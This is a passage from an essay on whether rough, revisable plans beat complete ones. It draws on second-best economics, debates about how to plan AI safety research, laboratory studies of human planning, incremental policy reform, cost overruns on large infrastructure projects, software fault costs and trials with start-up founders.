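Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave the economic version of Sen's wine example in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). Economic theory lists conditions that an ideal economy meets, such as competitive prices and a charge on pollution equal to the harm it does. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if an economy can't meet one of these conditions, it is generally no longer best to meet the others.

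Suppose one firm makes a product that causes pollution. The first unit is worth just under $100 to its buyer, and each further unit is worth $1 less than the one before. A unit costs $20 to make and does $50 of harm to people nearby. The benefit to society from Q units is their value to buyers minus both costs, or 30Q − Q²/2.

1. A monopolist with no pollution tax makes 40 units, because a higher output would lower its profit. The benefit to society is 400.
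2. If the government breaks up the monopoly, competition brings the price down to $20 and output rises to 80 units. The extra pollution turns the benefit into a loss of 800.
3. If the government keeps the monopoly and taxes pollution at $50 a unit, the firm cuts output to 15 units. The benefit falls to 337.5, counting the tax as money the government can spend.
4. If the government does both, output is 30 units and the benefit is 450, the highest possible.

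The ideal requires every reform, but any one reform alone makes things worse, so the starting point is a local peak like the restaurant owner's.

The example supports part of each side's case. A reformer who adopts features of the ideal one at a time loses 1,200 by starting with competition. Sen's reformer, who compares the actual results, would leave the monopoly alone because 400 is better than a loss of 800. But if that reformer considers only one change at a time, they will never find the 450, although here they miss a gain of only 50.

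### When nobody knows the way

All these remedies require some knowledge of the landscape, even if it is only knowing which reforms belong together. A planner without even that knowledge can still work on the obstacles that most plans share, as Wentworth advises in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*. If four of five equally likely routes to the tower cross the river, looking for a bridge has an 80% chance of being useful, compared with 20% for studying the details of one route.

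Wentworth applied this to his own research on AI safety. He had planned to aim AI systems directly at human values, but later decided that corrigibility, roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it, was probably a better target. He could continue most of his work because he had spent much of his time studying how minds form abstract concepts, which he thought both plans required. He also noticed two other researchers arriving at similar questions from different starting points, and took this as a sign that the obstacle was real.

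The advice protects against choosing the wrong plan from a list, but the plans can all share a mistake. Someone looking at a robot in a dead end of Lehman and Stanley's maze might sketch five ways to get past the last wall before the goal. The wall would look like the obstacle common to every plan, but working on it would waste time.

In *How Planning Helps*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people rely too much on complicated plans, perhaps because plans impress others, and that they would often do better to try something and react to the result. But trial and error works only if they keep track of the right things. A plan that nobody expects to follow can still help people notice what might matter, even if they can't predict which way to change it.

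A restaurant owner who records only ingredients and profit will find that fine ingredients lose money. But an owner with a rough plan for an expensive restaurant has a reason to try fine ingredients together with high prices and table service.

Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment provides some evidence for Hanson's point. In one version, they still rewarded novelty but recorded each robot's distance from the goal instead of its final position, so two robots in opposite corners could count as the same. The program solved the harder maze in 11 of 40 runs, compared with 39 when it recorded the position.

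Hanson concluded that it was too early to do much about the risks of AI. He thought a few people should work out what to track, and most of the effort should wait until something concrete goes wrong. That conclusion follows only if people can repair the first thing that goes wrong.

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob defends working without a complete plan in *Alignment is not all you need*. He was replying to Adam Jones, who had looked for plans covering the whole problem of AI safety and found none that were clear and well publicised. Vaintrob thinks people shouldn't try to write such plans yet, because researchers know little about what future systems will be like and a complete plan would commit them to the few parts of the problem they already understand. He recommends collecting several rough pictures of how things might go and doing good research to fill in what is missing. He accepts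 that some research is too far removed from any realistic use to be useful here.

One of the posts Vaintrob had in mind was by the writer Raemon, who had asked people to solve levels of a puzzle game by planning every move in advance, which they found very hard. Raemon replied to Vaintrob that real plans won't run from start to finish, but that researchers should still be able to explain how their work would help solve the hardest parts of the problem. Raemon plans the current round of work, sketches the later ones as concretely as possible, and expects to change them. Without the sketch, people tend to waste effort in ways they could have predicted.

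Raemon also worried about misleading signs of progress. Researchers who work on current AI systems can run experiments and get quick results, but it is unclear whether those results apply to systems far more capable than people. The researchers could improve their results every month and get no closer to the goal, like the robots that stopped just behind the wall. Vaintrob answered that the two largely agreed. He took the puzzle game to show that people should, if at all possible, avoid having to solve a complicated problem at the first attempt.

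## What experiments on people show

Psychologists have to infer how people plan from their behavior. They usually give people small puzzles on a screen and measure how long they pause before a move, what they look at and what they remember afterwards. In these puzzles, people leave much of a plan undecided and tend to think most about the parts that affect the next move. They also have habits that can keep them from finding the best route.

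### Measuring a plan in bits

*Optimal planning to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019) introduces a measure of how much planning a person has done. It uses the example of someone leaving home for the airport, who has to decide when to call a car but can wait until after security to decide whether to turn left or right for the gate. A plan that leaves the turn open should take less computation than one that settles it.

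Their measure compares a plan with a default of acting at random. If the plan takes an action with probability p and the default takes it with probability q, the cost of planning at that place is

Σ p · log₂(p/q),

added up over the possible actions. The result is in bits. At a corner with three streets, the default takes each street a third of the time.

| What the walker has decided at the corner | Cost in bits |
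|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| To avoid one of the three streets | 0.58 |
| To take one street 80% of the time and each of the others 10% | 0.66 |
| To take one particular street | 1.58 |

The total number of bits a plan requires is the sum of the bits for each place the planner might think about. Settling all twelve streets of the route to the tower takes about 19 bits. A rough plan that fixes the first street and rules out one street at each of the next three corners takes 3.3 bits. Choosing a street in advance for every corner in a town with 300 corners would take about 475 bits.

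At every step, the ideal planner in this theory makes a new plan with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for the computation that planning takes, allowing for the fact that it can plan again later. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, computed what such a planner would do in a building with four rooms. It planned the nearest steps and the doorways on the way to the goal in the most detail, and left most other places vague. The result is very close to a rough plan, although nobody built that into the calculation.

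To see whether people plan like this, Ho and colleagues recruited 40 people online and excluded one whose data were incomplete. Each person solved 48 puzzles on a nine-by-nine grid, using arrow keys to reach a goal worth 10 points and losing 5 points for entering a red square. The best routes from matching starting points on the two sides of the grid were equally long, but red squares blocked many of the routes on one side. The bottom corner on the open side had 227 best routes, and the opposite corner had 27. Keeping to one of 27 routes instead of one of 227 takes about three more bits of information, because log₂(227/27) is 3.07.

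People took longer to make their first move when they started on the obstructed side, as the theory predicts.

### What a pause can reveal

A longer pause doesn't show what took the extra time. People on the obstructed side may have been working out a more specific plan, but they may also have been looking over the red squares in front of them or double-checking because a mistake there would lose points.

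In the 2020 paper, Ho and colleagues tested some rival explanations. They had 50 people solve 50 mazes and compared planning cost with seven other measures of difficulty, including the length of the best route, the number of turns in it and the number of squares a standard search program had to consider. Planning cost predicted the pauses better than any of the others, but it accounted for only 12% of the variation in average pause from one maze to another.

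A second experiment tested whether people leave parts of a plan unfinished. Sixty people moved a circle through mazes, and in half of the 64 rounds the circle vanished for three-quarters of a second and reappeared somewhere random. People should take longer to move again if they had not already planned what to do from the new position. They did take longer when the theory predicted that they had more new planning to do. But the effect became much weaker once Ho and colleagues allowed for how far the circle had jumped, and the distance was a better predictor. Perhaps people needed longer to find a circle that had moved a long way.

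### Leaving obstacles off the map

People can also save effort by simplifying the problem before they plan. This is abstraction, as in the programs that ignored doors while choosing rooms. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2022) proposed that people choose a simplified map by weighing how well it works against how much it contains. In this model, a map's score is the result of acting on the plan it leads to, minus the number of obstacles it shows.

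Suppose a maze has seven obstacles, only two of which affect the best route, and that route takes 20 moves. A map loses one point for each move the planner makes and one for each obstacle it shows. A map showing only the two relevant obstacles scores −20 − 2 = −22. A map showing all seven leads to the same route but scores −27. If the map shows only one of the two, the planner runs into the other and needs 30 moves, so the map scores −31. The best map therefore leaves out five obstacles. One can test whether an obstacle belongs on the map by checking if removing it from the maze would change the best route. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* compares such a map to a road map, which leaves out the trees and houses that a satellite photograph would include.

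In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles apiece. After each maze they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They were generally more aware of the obstacles that the theory predicted would be on the map.

People might have noticed whatever was close to their route, so Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still mattered, because they blocked what would otherwise have been a better one. Afterwards, 78 people saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. The theory again predicted which obstacles they remembered.

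Two comparison groups helped to rule out other explanations. One group looked at the same patterns for as long as the planners had, while doing a task that needed no planning. The other followed a trail of markers along a route one of the planners had taken, making the same moves without having to choose them. What these groups remembered did not fully explain what the planners remembered. In another version of the experiment, people could see an obstacle only by moving the mouse over it, and they tended to uncover the ones that mattered. The planning experiments involved 825 people, not counting the two comparison groups.

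This is much stronger evidence than the pauses, because several kinds of measurement agree. It doesn't show how people work out which obstacles matter, which is hard to do without already knowing the best route. Ho and colleagues leave that question for later work. Leon Lang raised the same difficulty about Wentworth's recipe for heuristics, in which the planner has to know which constraints to drop.

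People can also keep using a simplified picture of a problem after it stops being useful. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (2023) proposes that people avoid both the effort of keeping track of details and the effort of switching from one simplified picture to another. In its two online experiments, people could choose between different families of simplified pictures. According to the paper, avoiding these two kinds of effort explains why people can plan flexibly and still get stuck on one way of seeing a problem. Revising a rough plan often may therefore not be enough. For example, a walker who left the river off their mental map can keep revising the route without asking whether the map is missing something.

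### Paying to look ahead

To judge whether people plan too much or too little, an experimenter has to see their planning and know what they give up to do it. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, by Callaway, Lieder and colleagues, describes an experiment in which mouse clicks stood for steps of planning. People chose a route through three places in a diagram, each of which held a hidden gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Before choosing, they could click on any place to reveal its value, losing one point per click.

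There were three ways to start, each leading to a single second place and then to a choice of two final places, which made six routes. All four amounts were equally likely, so an unchecked route was worth 0 on average. Half of the time, the first click uncovered a gain, which averaged 7.5 points, and the person could take that route. Otherwise they could take another route, still worth 0 on average. The first click was therefore worth 3.75 points on average, or 2.75 after the fee.

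Suppose the first click reveals a gain of 10 at the start of a route. Checking the second place can't change the choice by itself, because even a loss of 10 there would only make the route as good as the others. Checking one of the two final places is worth another 3.75, since the person can still choose between them. The best strategy is therefore to check a final place next. After finding a large gain at the start, people did this only 29% of the time and checked the second place 52% of the time.

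The experiment included 51 people, who solved 30 such problems each.

- They earned 6.5 points per problem on average, about 70% of what the best strategy earned.
- Nearly all of the loss came from how they looked ahead. Once they had stopped clicking, they took the best route given what they had seen 98.6% of the time.
- In 45% of cases, they didn't make the best available choice about where to look or when to stop. But many of their choices were nearly as good, and overall they got 86.8% of the possible value of computation, after fees.
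- When they departed from the best strategy, they stopped too early 28% of the time and too late only 6% of the time. In the remaining cases, they looked in the wrong place.

Individuals differed a great deal. Some got almost all of the possible value from their clicks and some got none.

"Too early" here counts only the fee. If thinking ahead is also tiring, it may be sensible to stop sooner than the best strategy would. In a dissertation, Felso added a personal penalty for looking further ahead to a model of this kind, and the new model explained people's planning better than simpler ones did. On that account, some people who seemed to plan badly were saving effort that the experimenters hadn't counted.

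Checking the next step first is also a reasonable habit outside the laboratory, where people often can't see their later options until they have thought about the earlier ones. But people can give up the habit when it doesn't suit the problem. In a later version of the task, the possible gains and losses tripled at each step, so the last places mattered most, and people were most likely to check one of those first. However, they had been told where the large amounts were and got immediate feedback on every route, unlike someone walking through a strange town.

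### Refusing to look past a loss

A planner can also save effort by pruning, which means dropping a line of thought as soon as it looks bad. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people prune on reaching a large loss, even when doing so costs them money.

Forty-six volunteers learned to move between six boxes on a screen, with two possible moves from each box. They then planned sequences of two to eight moves; eight moves allow 256 sequences. Ordinary moves gained or lost 20 pence. The task also included a large gain of 140 pence and a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group. In the group with the 140-pence loss, people could always do equally well by avoiding it, so ignoring whatever came after it lost them no money. In the other two groups, the best sequence sometimes went through the large loss to reach the large gain.

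Suppose one route loses 70 and then gains 140, while another gains 20 twice. The first earns 70 in total and the second earns 40. Someone who stops planning at the loss counts only the −70 and takes the second route.

Huys and colleagues fitted several models to people's choices. The best model predicted 91% of the choices, compared with 77% for a model in which people considered every sequence to the end. In the best model, 40 of the 46 people were more likely to stop thinking after a large loss than after any other move. This tendency was about as strong in the groups where it cost people money as in the group where it was harmless, which suggests that it was closer to a reflex than a calculated saving of effort.

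Ordinary dislike of losses doesn't explain the result. People did give large losses about 1.4 times the weight of equal gains, but adding pruning still improved the model after allowing for this. In the example above, a loss of 70 would count as 98, and the first route would still be slightly better, at 42 against 40.

Despite this reflex, people often accepted a loss at the start of a short sequence to get the gain that followed. In sequences of four or five moves, they were more likely to find the best route if its loss came in the first half. They most readily abandoned long plans in which the loss came late.

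Pruning could keep a person from finding a better plan that starts with a loss. The restaurant owner who stops thinking at "fine ingredients lose money" never considers adding table service and charging high prices. Pruning does no harm when the loss is permanent, as with the gate that locks for good on the wrong side of the tower, because there is nothing useful to think about beyond it. People in this experiment could recover from every loss, so it can't show whether they would treat recoverable and permanent losses differently.

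### From small puzzles to chess

In their February 2026 review of the field, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues point out that most planning experiments use simple tasks that people learn quickly and have little reason to care about. These tasks also produce small datasets. The first open question they list is whether the findings hold in less controlled settings.

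In one experiment in the review, people watched a pattern of discs of different sizes scroll down a touchscreen and traced the path that would collect the largest ones. They preferred to reduce their thinking by looking fewer steps ahead or updating their plans less often, rather than by judging the discs less precisely. So when planning gets demanding, one of the first things people cut back may be re-evaluation, which rough plans depend on.

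Researchers have started to use harder games. In one, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four by nine squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions, far too many for anyone to examine. One model predicts people's moves well. It explores the most promising moves first, prunes weak ones and sometimes overlooks part of the board. In this model, stronger players look further ahead.

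In a much larger study, of 12.5 million online chess games, researchers used a chess program to estimate how much a player could gain in each position by thinking longer. Players spent more time on positions where thinking helped more, and this tendency was greater in stronger players. This agrees with Callaway's finding that people are fairly good at deciding when to think. But these players had practised, often for years, in a game whose rules never change. Kuperwajs and colleagues say that there is still no step-by-step theory of how people plan in chess.

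### Pedestrians who follow the direction of their destination

In *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities*, Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied 552,478 walks by 14,380 people in Boston and San Francisco, using location data from a phone app. People's routes were longer than the shortest available ones. The relative difference grew with the length of the trip up to about a kilometre, then mostly levelled off.

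People's routes differed significantly between the outward and return directions, both when one person made the trip repeatedly and when the researchers combined the trips of different people. Misjudging how long streets are would not alone explain this difference. A street is equally long in both directions, so someone who relies on distance should have the same preferences going out and coming back.

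Bongiorno and colleagues explained this with a rule based on direction. For each stretch of street, they multiply its length by the angle between the street and the straight line to the destination. Under this rule, the walker prefers the route with the lowest total. In their example, two routes are 935 and 938 metres long, a difference too small to notice. The longer route points towards the destination more of the time, so it scores 400, compared with 516 for the shorter one.

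A small grid shows why this rule makes people return by a different street. Suppose the tower is three blocks east and one block north on a grid of 100-metre blocks, and the walker measures the angle at the start of each block.

1. If the walker goes north first, they start 71.6 degrees off the direction of the tower. After one block the tower is straight ahead. The score is 100 metres times 1.25 radians, or 125.
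2. If they go east first, the three angles are 18.4, 26.6 and 45 degrees, and the last block points straight at the tower. The angles add up to 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians, for a score of 157.
3. So they go north first and then east.
4. On the way back, the station is three blocks west and one block south. By the same reasoning they go south first and then west, along a different street.

Both routes are 400 metres long, so distance gives no reason to prefer either.

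The researchers then compared this rule with one based on distance, allowing for random errors of judgement in both. For trips between points 150 metres apart, the direction rule explained 68% of walks better than the distance rule did. At one kilometre, it did so for only 53% of walks, and 50% would be a tie. The results were similar in the two cities, although San Francisco's streets form a grid and Boston's are irregular. Bongiorno and colleagues suggest that people rely on direction for short trips, where it is easy and the detour is small, and pay more attention to distance when a detour would add a lot of walking.

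That would be a sensible way to decide how much to plan, but the data can't confirm it. The researchers didn't know who the walkers were, why they were out or how well they knew the area, and some may have gone out of their way for a shop or a quieter street. It is also unclear whether people chose each street as they came to it, because the direction rule scores whole routes and assumes the walker knows the map. Someone who planned the whole route at home could follow the rule too. The walks are good evidence that people steer by direction, but weaker evidence that they put off choosing later streets.

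### What the tasks leave out

Hardly any of these experiments let people choose to go back a step. Bao, Fu and Ma designed one that does, described in *Undoing in human planning*. People connected as many dots as they could on a map with a line of limited length, and in some rounds they could undo any of their moves. Undoing helped, and people did it more often after errors than after correct moves. They also tended to pause for a long time before undoing several moves in a row. This is direct evidence that people can notice that a plan has gone wrong and go back, as the case for rough plans requires. However, people differed widely in how often they undid moves, and they could see the whole map.

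The experiments provide even less evidence about steps that nobody can undo. Entering a red square in the 2019 grids took one cent off a person's payment. A bad route in Callaway's task lost at most 30 points, and the next problem began a minute later. Rauchs and Willinger found the irreversibility effect in the laboratory, but it concerns choices that the planner already knows are irreversible. Hardly any of the planning tasks contain an irreversible step, so they can't show much about whether people look for one before they reach it.

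Stopping the search too early, as people were found to do, would matter much more if a rare but large loss were possible. If a place on someone's planned route had a 1% chance of losing them 1,000 points, and a safe route were available, checking that place would be worth 10 points, compared with 3.75 for the first click in the original task. A person who skipped the check would lose nothing 99 times in 100, so they would rarely get the kind of feedback that helped people adjust their planning in the experiments.

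## What policies, large projects and new firms show

The records of policies and projects are harder to interpret than tests of planning programs, because nobody can repeat a tax reform or the building of a dam with a different plan, and the results may take years to appear.

### Small steps in government

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper defended piecemeal reform against attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. A piecemeal reformer looks for the most urgent evils and changes one institution at a time, for example by introducing a new tax or a new kind of insurance. If a change goes wrong, it does limited damage and the reformer can adjust it.

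Popper also thought that small steps make it easier to learn. If a government changes ten rules in a year and unemployment rises, any of 1,023 combinations of those changes might have caused the rise. With only one change, there is just one such possibility to check, although unemployment may have risen for some other reason.

In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) defended small steps as the only practical method for complex problems. He imagined an administrator in charge of policy on inflation. A fully rational administrator would list every relevant value, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one is worth giving up for another. They would then compare all possible policies, from abolishing markets to abolishing public controls. Lindblom thought this was possible only for very simple problems.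 For complex ones, officials choose a simple goal, such as level prices, and compare a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one. They try one, see what happens, and repeat the process.

Officials who ignore most of a policy's consequences will miss some harms. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, Lindblom's answer was that every important interest has a watchdog. If a new road would ruin a row of shops, the shopkeepers will complain even if the planners never thought of them. Other people point out errors, so planners don't have to look for all of them. This works less well for people who can't complain, such as those not yet born.

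### When small steps teach too little

Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner criticised this approach in *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All* (1979). Small steps are a poor guide if their effects appear late or only past some threshold, and officials need to understand how a policy works to know whether that will happen.

Suppose officials issue one permit a year for a chemical and test the water every year, but the harm from each permit takes ten years to appear. By the time the harm from the first permit appears, they have issued nine more. Although each step was small and they never skipped a test, they can no longer prevent most of the damage.

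When a policy's effects appear only past a threshold, small steps can make a harmful policy look safe or a useful one look useless. A town that adds one well at a time may see little change until the wells take more water than the rain puts back, after which the water table keeps falling. A town that tests a flood wall by building half of it may wrongly conclude that flood walls don't work, because water still gets through the gap. And if a step permanently destroys something, such as an old forest, the reformer can't correct it afterwards and has lost the option value of waiting.

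Yehezkel Dror, another critic of Lindblom, argued in 1964 that small changes are enough only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and neither the problems nor the available remedies are changing much. A country facing a new disease meets none of these conditions.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a compromise in *Mixed-Scanning* (1967). He compared it to watching the weather with two cameras, a wide-angle one that covers the whole sky in little detail and another that zooms in on anything unusual. Officials would similarly review the main options roughly, make the fundamental decisions and work out the rest in small steps.

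One of his examples was American defence spending, which roughly doubled as a share of national output when the United States entered the Korean War and then stayed near the new level. A single large decision had set the starting point for the later budgets, which look like a series of small steps.

Officials can use Etzioni's method without the picture of a perfect society that Sen and Gaus distrusted, but they have to recognise a fundamental decision before they make it, as the walker had to recognise the dangerous corner. They could miss one, since the first permit for the slow-acting chemical would probably have looked minor.

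These writers argued mainly from examples, and a rough policy and an ambitious one rarely aim at the same goal. Raghu Garud and Peter Karnøe described a case where they did in *Bricolage versus breakthrough* (2003). Danish builders began with simple wind turbines and improved them step by step, while American engineers tried to leap ahead with advanced designs. The Danish machines were more reliable, and Danish firms came to lead the industry. But Garud and Karnøe chose the case knowing how it had ended, and the two countries differed in many ways besides how they planned.

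### The Hiding Hand

Nobody can build a dam as a series of small experiments. People who begin a large project on a rough plan are betting that they can solve problems as they come up. In *The principle of the hiding hand* (1967), the economist Albert Hirschman gave a reason to expect that they can. He began with a paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, that opened in 1953 and got about 85% of its raw material from nearby bamboo forests. A few years later the bamboo flowered and died, which happens only once every 50 to 70 years. The dead bamboo fell apart when workers tried to float it down the river. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo from villages across the province and started research on other fast-growing plants.

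Hirschman thought this was more than luck. People can't count on a creative solution before they have found it, so they tend to underestimate their ability to solve problems. If they also underestimate the problems by about as much, the two errors cancel out. He used the name "Hiding Hand" for whatever conceals the difficulties.

Suppose a project will bring benefits worth 100 and the planners expect it to cost 80. Unforeseen trouble will add 50 to the cost, but ingenuity will save 40 of that, so the true cost is 90.

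- Planners who foresee both the trouble and the solutions expect a gain of 10 and go ahead.
- Planners who foresee only the trouble expect to lose 30 and refuse.
- Planners who foresee neither expect a gain of 20, go ahead and end up with 10.

But planners who foresee neither would also go ahead if ingenuity were going to save only 10, and they would then lose 20. Their ignorance therefore leads them to start bad projects as well as good ones.

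Hirschman added that the difficulties must not appear too soon, because people work hardest to save a project after they have committed so much money, time and prestige to it that they are "caught". He compared two British colonial projects in East Africa that ran into similar financial trouble. The government abandoned a groundnut-growing scheme after a few years, but the managers of a hydroelectric station in Uganda kept it going and built transmission lines to reach new customers. Hirschman admitted that the station's survival didn't prove it had been a good investment.

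Hirschman's planners succeed partly because they can't turn back, whereas the usual case for rough plans relies on that option to keep the planner safe. His planners keep looking for new ways to finish the project but have little reason to ask whether they should finish it.

Hirschman called the Hiding Hand a crutch, warned that relying on it made failures more likely, and hoped planners would soon learn to do without it. Others used the idea less cautiously. Flyvbjerg, in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, sees the same reasoning in a remark by Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco. Brown wrote about a transit terminal that was some $300 million over budget, and said that if people knew the real cost from the start, "nothing would ever be approved".

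### What happened to 2,062 projects

Hirschman had studied 11 projects. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested his idea on 2,062 projects from 104 countries, including dams, railways and roads. After adjusting for inflation, they divided each project's actual cost by the cost forecast at the time of the decision to build. They did the same for benefits, measured by use in the first year, such as the number of passengers on a railway.

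On average, benefits fell short of their forecast. If Hirschman was right about the typical project, they should have exceeded it by more than costs exceeded theirs.

| Type of project | Average cost, as % of forecast | Average benefit, as % of forecast | Projects where benefits beat their forecast by more than costs did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 196% | 89% | 18% |
| Railways | 140% | 66% | 17% |
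| Power plants | 136% | 94% | 26% |
| Bridges | 132% | 96% | 38% |
| Roads | 124% | 96% | 25% |
| All eight types | 139% | 90% | 22% |

The last column covers the 327 projects for which Flyvbjerg and Sunstein had both cost and benefit figures. On average, these projects cost 153% of forecast and delivered 89% of the forecast benefits. At those averages, a project that promised $1.50 in benefits for every dollar spent would return about 87 cents.

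Some projects did fit Hirschman's account. A German light-rail line between Karlsruhe and Bretten cost 78% more than forecast, but its benefits were 158% higher than forecast. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein see such cases as exceptions. They attribute the outcomes of the other 78% of projects to a "Malevolent Hiding Hand", which hides both high costs and low benefits.

They also looked for signs that planners had learned from earlier projects. Among 1,271 projects that opened between 1927 and 2011, they found no significant trend in cost overruns, while the shortfall in benefits relative to forecasts grew by about half a percentage point a year. People who plan only one railway can learn little from their own mistakes, and later planners apparently didn't learn much from those mistakes either.

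This is strong evidence that planners shouldn't expect unforeseen benefits to offset unforeseen costs. It is weaker evidence about rough plans. Only finished projects have a final cost and a first year of use, so the sample leaves out projects that were stopped in time. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein expect that missing data make their results too favourable, because people often don't release figures for badly run projects. They also point out that promoters sometimes understate costs on purpose to win approval. Overruns of that kind are little evidence of how well people can correct a plan. The sample also allows no direct comparison, because nobody built the same project from both a rough plan and a careful one.

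### A dispute about what counts as a rescue

The management researcher Lavagnon Ika replied in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* (2018) that the test misrepresented Hirschman's argument and left out benefits over a project's whole life, unintended effects and the problem-solving that Hirschman cared about most. Ika instead examined 161 projects financed by the World Bank. About 13% were badly managed by the usual standards but successful in the end, compared with 3% that were both badly managed and unsuccessful. Lepenies (2018) objected more broadly to judging a qualitative idea with a large statistical sample.

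Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, answered that Ika's figures came from project supervisors, who rated projects from memory on a seven-point scale. People tend to remember results as better than they were. Ika also counted ratings of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so even random ratings would tend to show more successes than failures.

The complaint about the scale is correct but explains little of the result. If supervisors had rated both management and outcome at random, badly managed successes would have outnumbered complete failures by only 4 to 3, but Ika found a ratio of about 4 to 1. The reliance on memory is a more serious problem, especially since the comparison is between about 21 projects and 5.

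Flyvbjerg cites a review of transport projects which found that wider benefits, where they exist, typically add 10 to 20%. Adding 20% to the average benefit in the group of 327 projects would raise it from 89% of the forecast to 107%, still far below the average cost of 153%.

Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023), in *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, estimated the benefits of 43 dams over 40 years from the cost of generating the same electricity with fossil fuels. This avoided relying on first-year benefits or remembered ratings. Of the 23 dams that went more than 10% over budget, 14 were still worth more than they cost, with a total gain of $11.3 billion. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins credited the Hiding Hand with these successes. The other nine dams lost $2.3 billion in total, about three-quarters of it on a single Colombian dam.

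The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they define a rescue differently. Suppose a dam is expected to cost 100 and bring benefits of 200, but actually costs 150 and brings benefits of 220. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein would count it as a case of the Malevolent Hiding Hand, because costs rose by 50% and benefits by only 10%. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins would count it as a case that supports Hirschman, because its benefits still exceed its cost by 70.

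Neither definition captures what Hirschman meant. The dam may have survived because its expected benefits left a large margin for error, without any unexpected ingenuity. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins give figures for each dam. Of the 23 that went over budget, only seven exceeded their forecast benefits by a larger proportion than their forecast costs. Many of the other successful dams had started with a good margin. This is useful to a planner who can't foresee every problem, because they can check the margin for error before they start.

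### Whether late fixes cost more in software

Code is easier to change than poured foundations, but software engineers have long believed that a fault takes far more work to fix the later someone finds it. If they are right, a rough plan is risky in software too, because most of the corrections to it come late.

The belief that software faults cost far more to fix the later they are found dates from the 1970s, when programmers still used punched cards. Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) included a chart in which the cost of fixing a fault in a large project rose about a hundredfold before delivery. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly all later citations to that book and related work by Boehm. One later paper listed nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's book used real project data, and several of the others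 used made-up examples.

Menzies and colleagues then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged their working time and recorded when each fault arose and when they removed it. The median times, in minutes, were:

| Where the fault arose | Fixed at the first review | Fixed when combining the parts | Fixed when testing the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
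| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

At these rates, a team that left ten design faults until it tested the whole system would spend about 130 minutes on them instead of 110. If the delay increased the time a hundredfold, the team would spend 183 hours.

Nearly all the differences were statistically insignificant. The exception was faults from the planning stage, which took three times as long to fix in early tests of the code as in a review of the requirements. But the times varied so much that a moderate increase would be hard to detect. One in ten requirements faults took more than 126 minutes to fix during testing of the whole system, compared with 42 minutes at the first review. The data still rule out anything like a hundredfold increase in these projects.

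The projects were also easy to correct. The median team had six people and the median project lasted 61 days. All the teams followed a method in which developers inspect their work after each stage, and two of the paper's authors worked for the institute that developed the method. The teams removed 44% of faults before they started writing code. So these results describe how much work late fixes take when a team checks often, and they might be very different for a team that checked its work only at the end.

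The data also don't cover what happens after delivery. Once customers depend on a program, correcting it involves much more than changing the code. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM have reported that fixing a fault in a large project can cost more than a hundred times as much after delivery as early on, though they didn't publish the underlying figures.

Menzies and colleagues suggest that the old rule may still hold for very large systems and for decisions about a system's basic structure. In their example, the designers of an aircraft carrier have to settle its overall design early because they can't afford to change it later, but programmers can develop the software for its radar displays in small steps if the connections between the parts are well defined. This is close to Etzioni's compromise, which is easier to apply here because engineers usually know which parts everything else depends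 on.

### Teaching founders to test their ideas

The founder of a new firm usually has a rough plan, such as a guess about who will buy a product and why. After each disappointment, the founder must decide whether to carry on, change the plan or give up. Researchers can study these decisions with randomised trials because there are many founders and some can be trained differently from others.

*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, by Camuffo, Cordova and Gambardella, reports the first such trial, which involved 116 Italian start-ups. All the founders attended ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether an idea was feasible. The only difference was that half the courses also taught founders to state a theory of why their idea should work, derive predictions from it and test them rigorously. The other founders judged the feedback in their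 own way. The founders who learned the scientific approach performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea.

*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) reported on four trials involving 759 firms. Founders who learned the scientific approach were more likely to abandon their ideas. They also tended to make a few major changes of strategy (pivots), while other founders more often made none or kept changing. The effects were similar across the trials, according to *The science of navigating business uncertainty*, a summary from SDA Bocconi, the business school of some of the researchers.

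An example shows why a few changes might be better than none or many. Suppose one idea in four is good, and a test with customers goes well for 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. A founder who explains away every failed test will probably be stuck with a bad idea. But a founder who runs five tests and gives up after any failure will drop two-thirds of the good ideas. If they decide beforehand to give up only if three or more of the five tests fail, they will keep 94% of the good ideas and drop 94% of the bad ones.

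Founders in both groups learned to collect feedback, so the trials suggest that collecting it isn't enough. Founders also need a reason for the direction they have chosen and some idea of what result would show that it is wrong. This supports Hanson's view that trial and error works only if people keep track of the right things.

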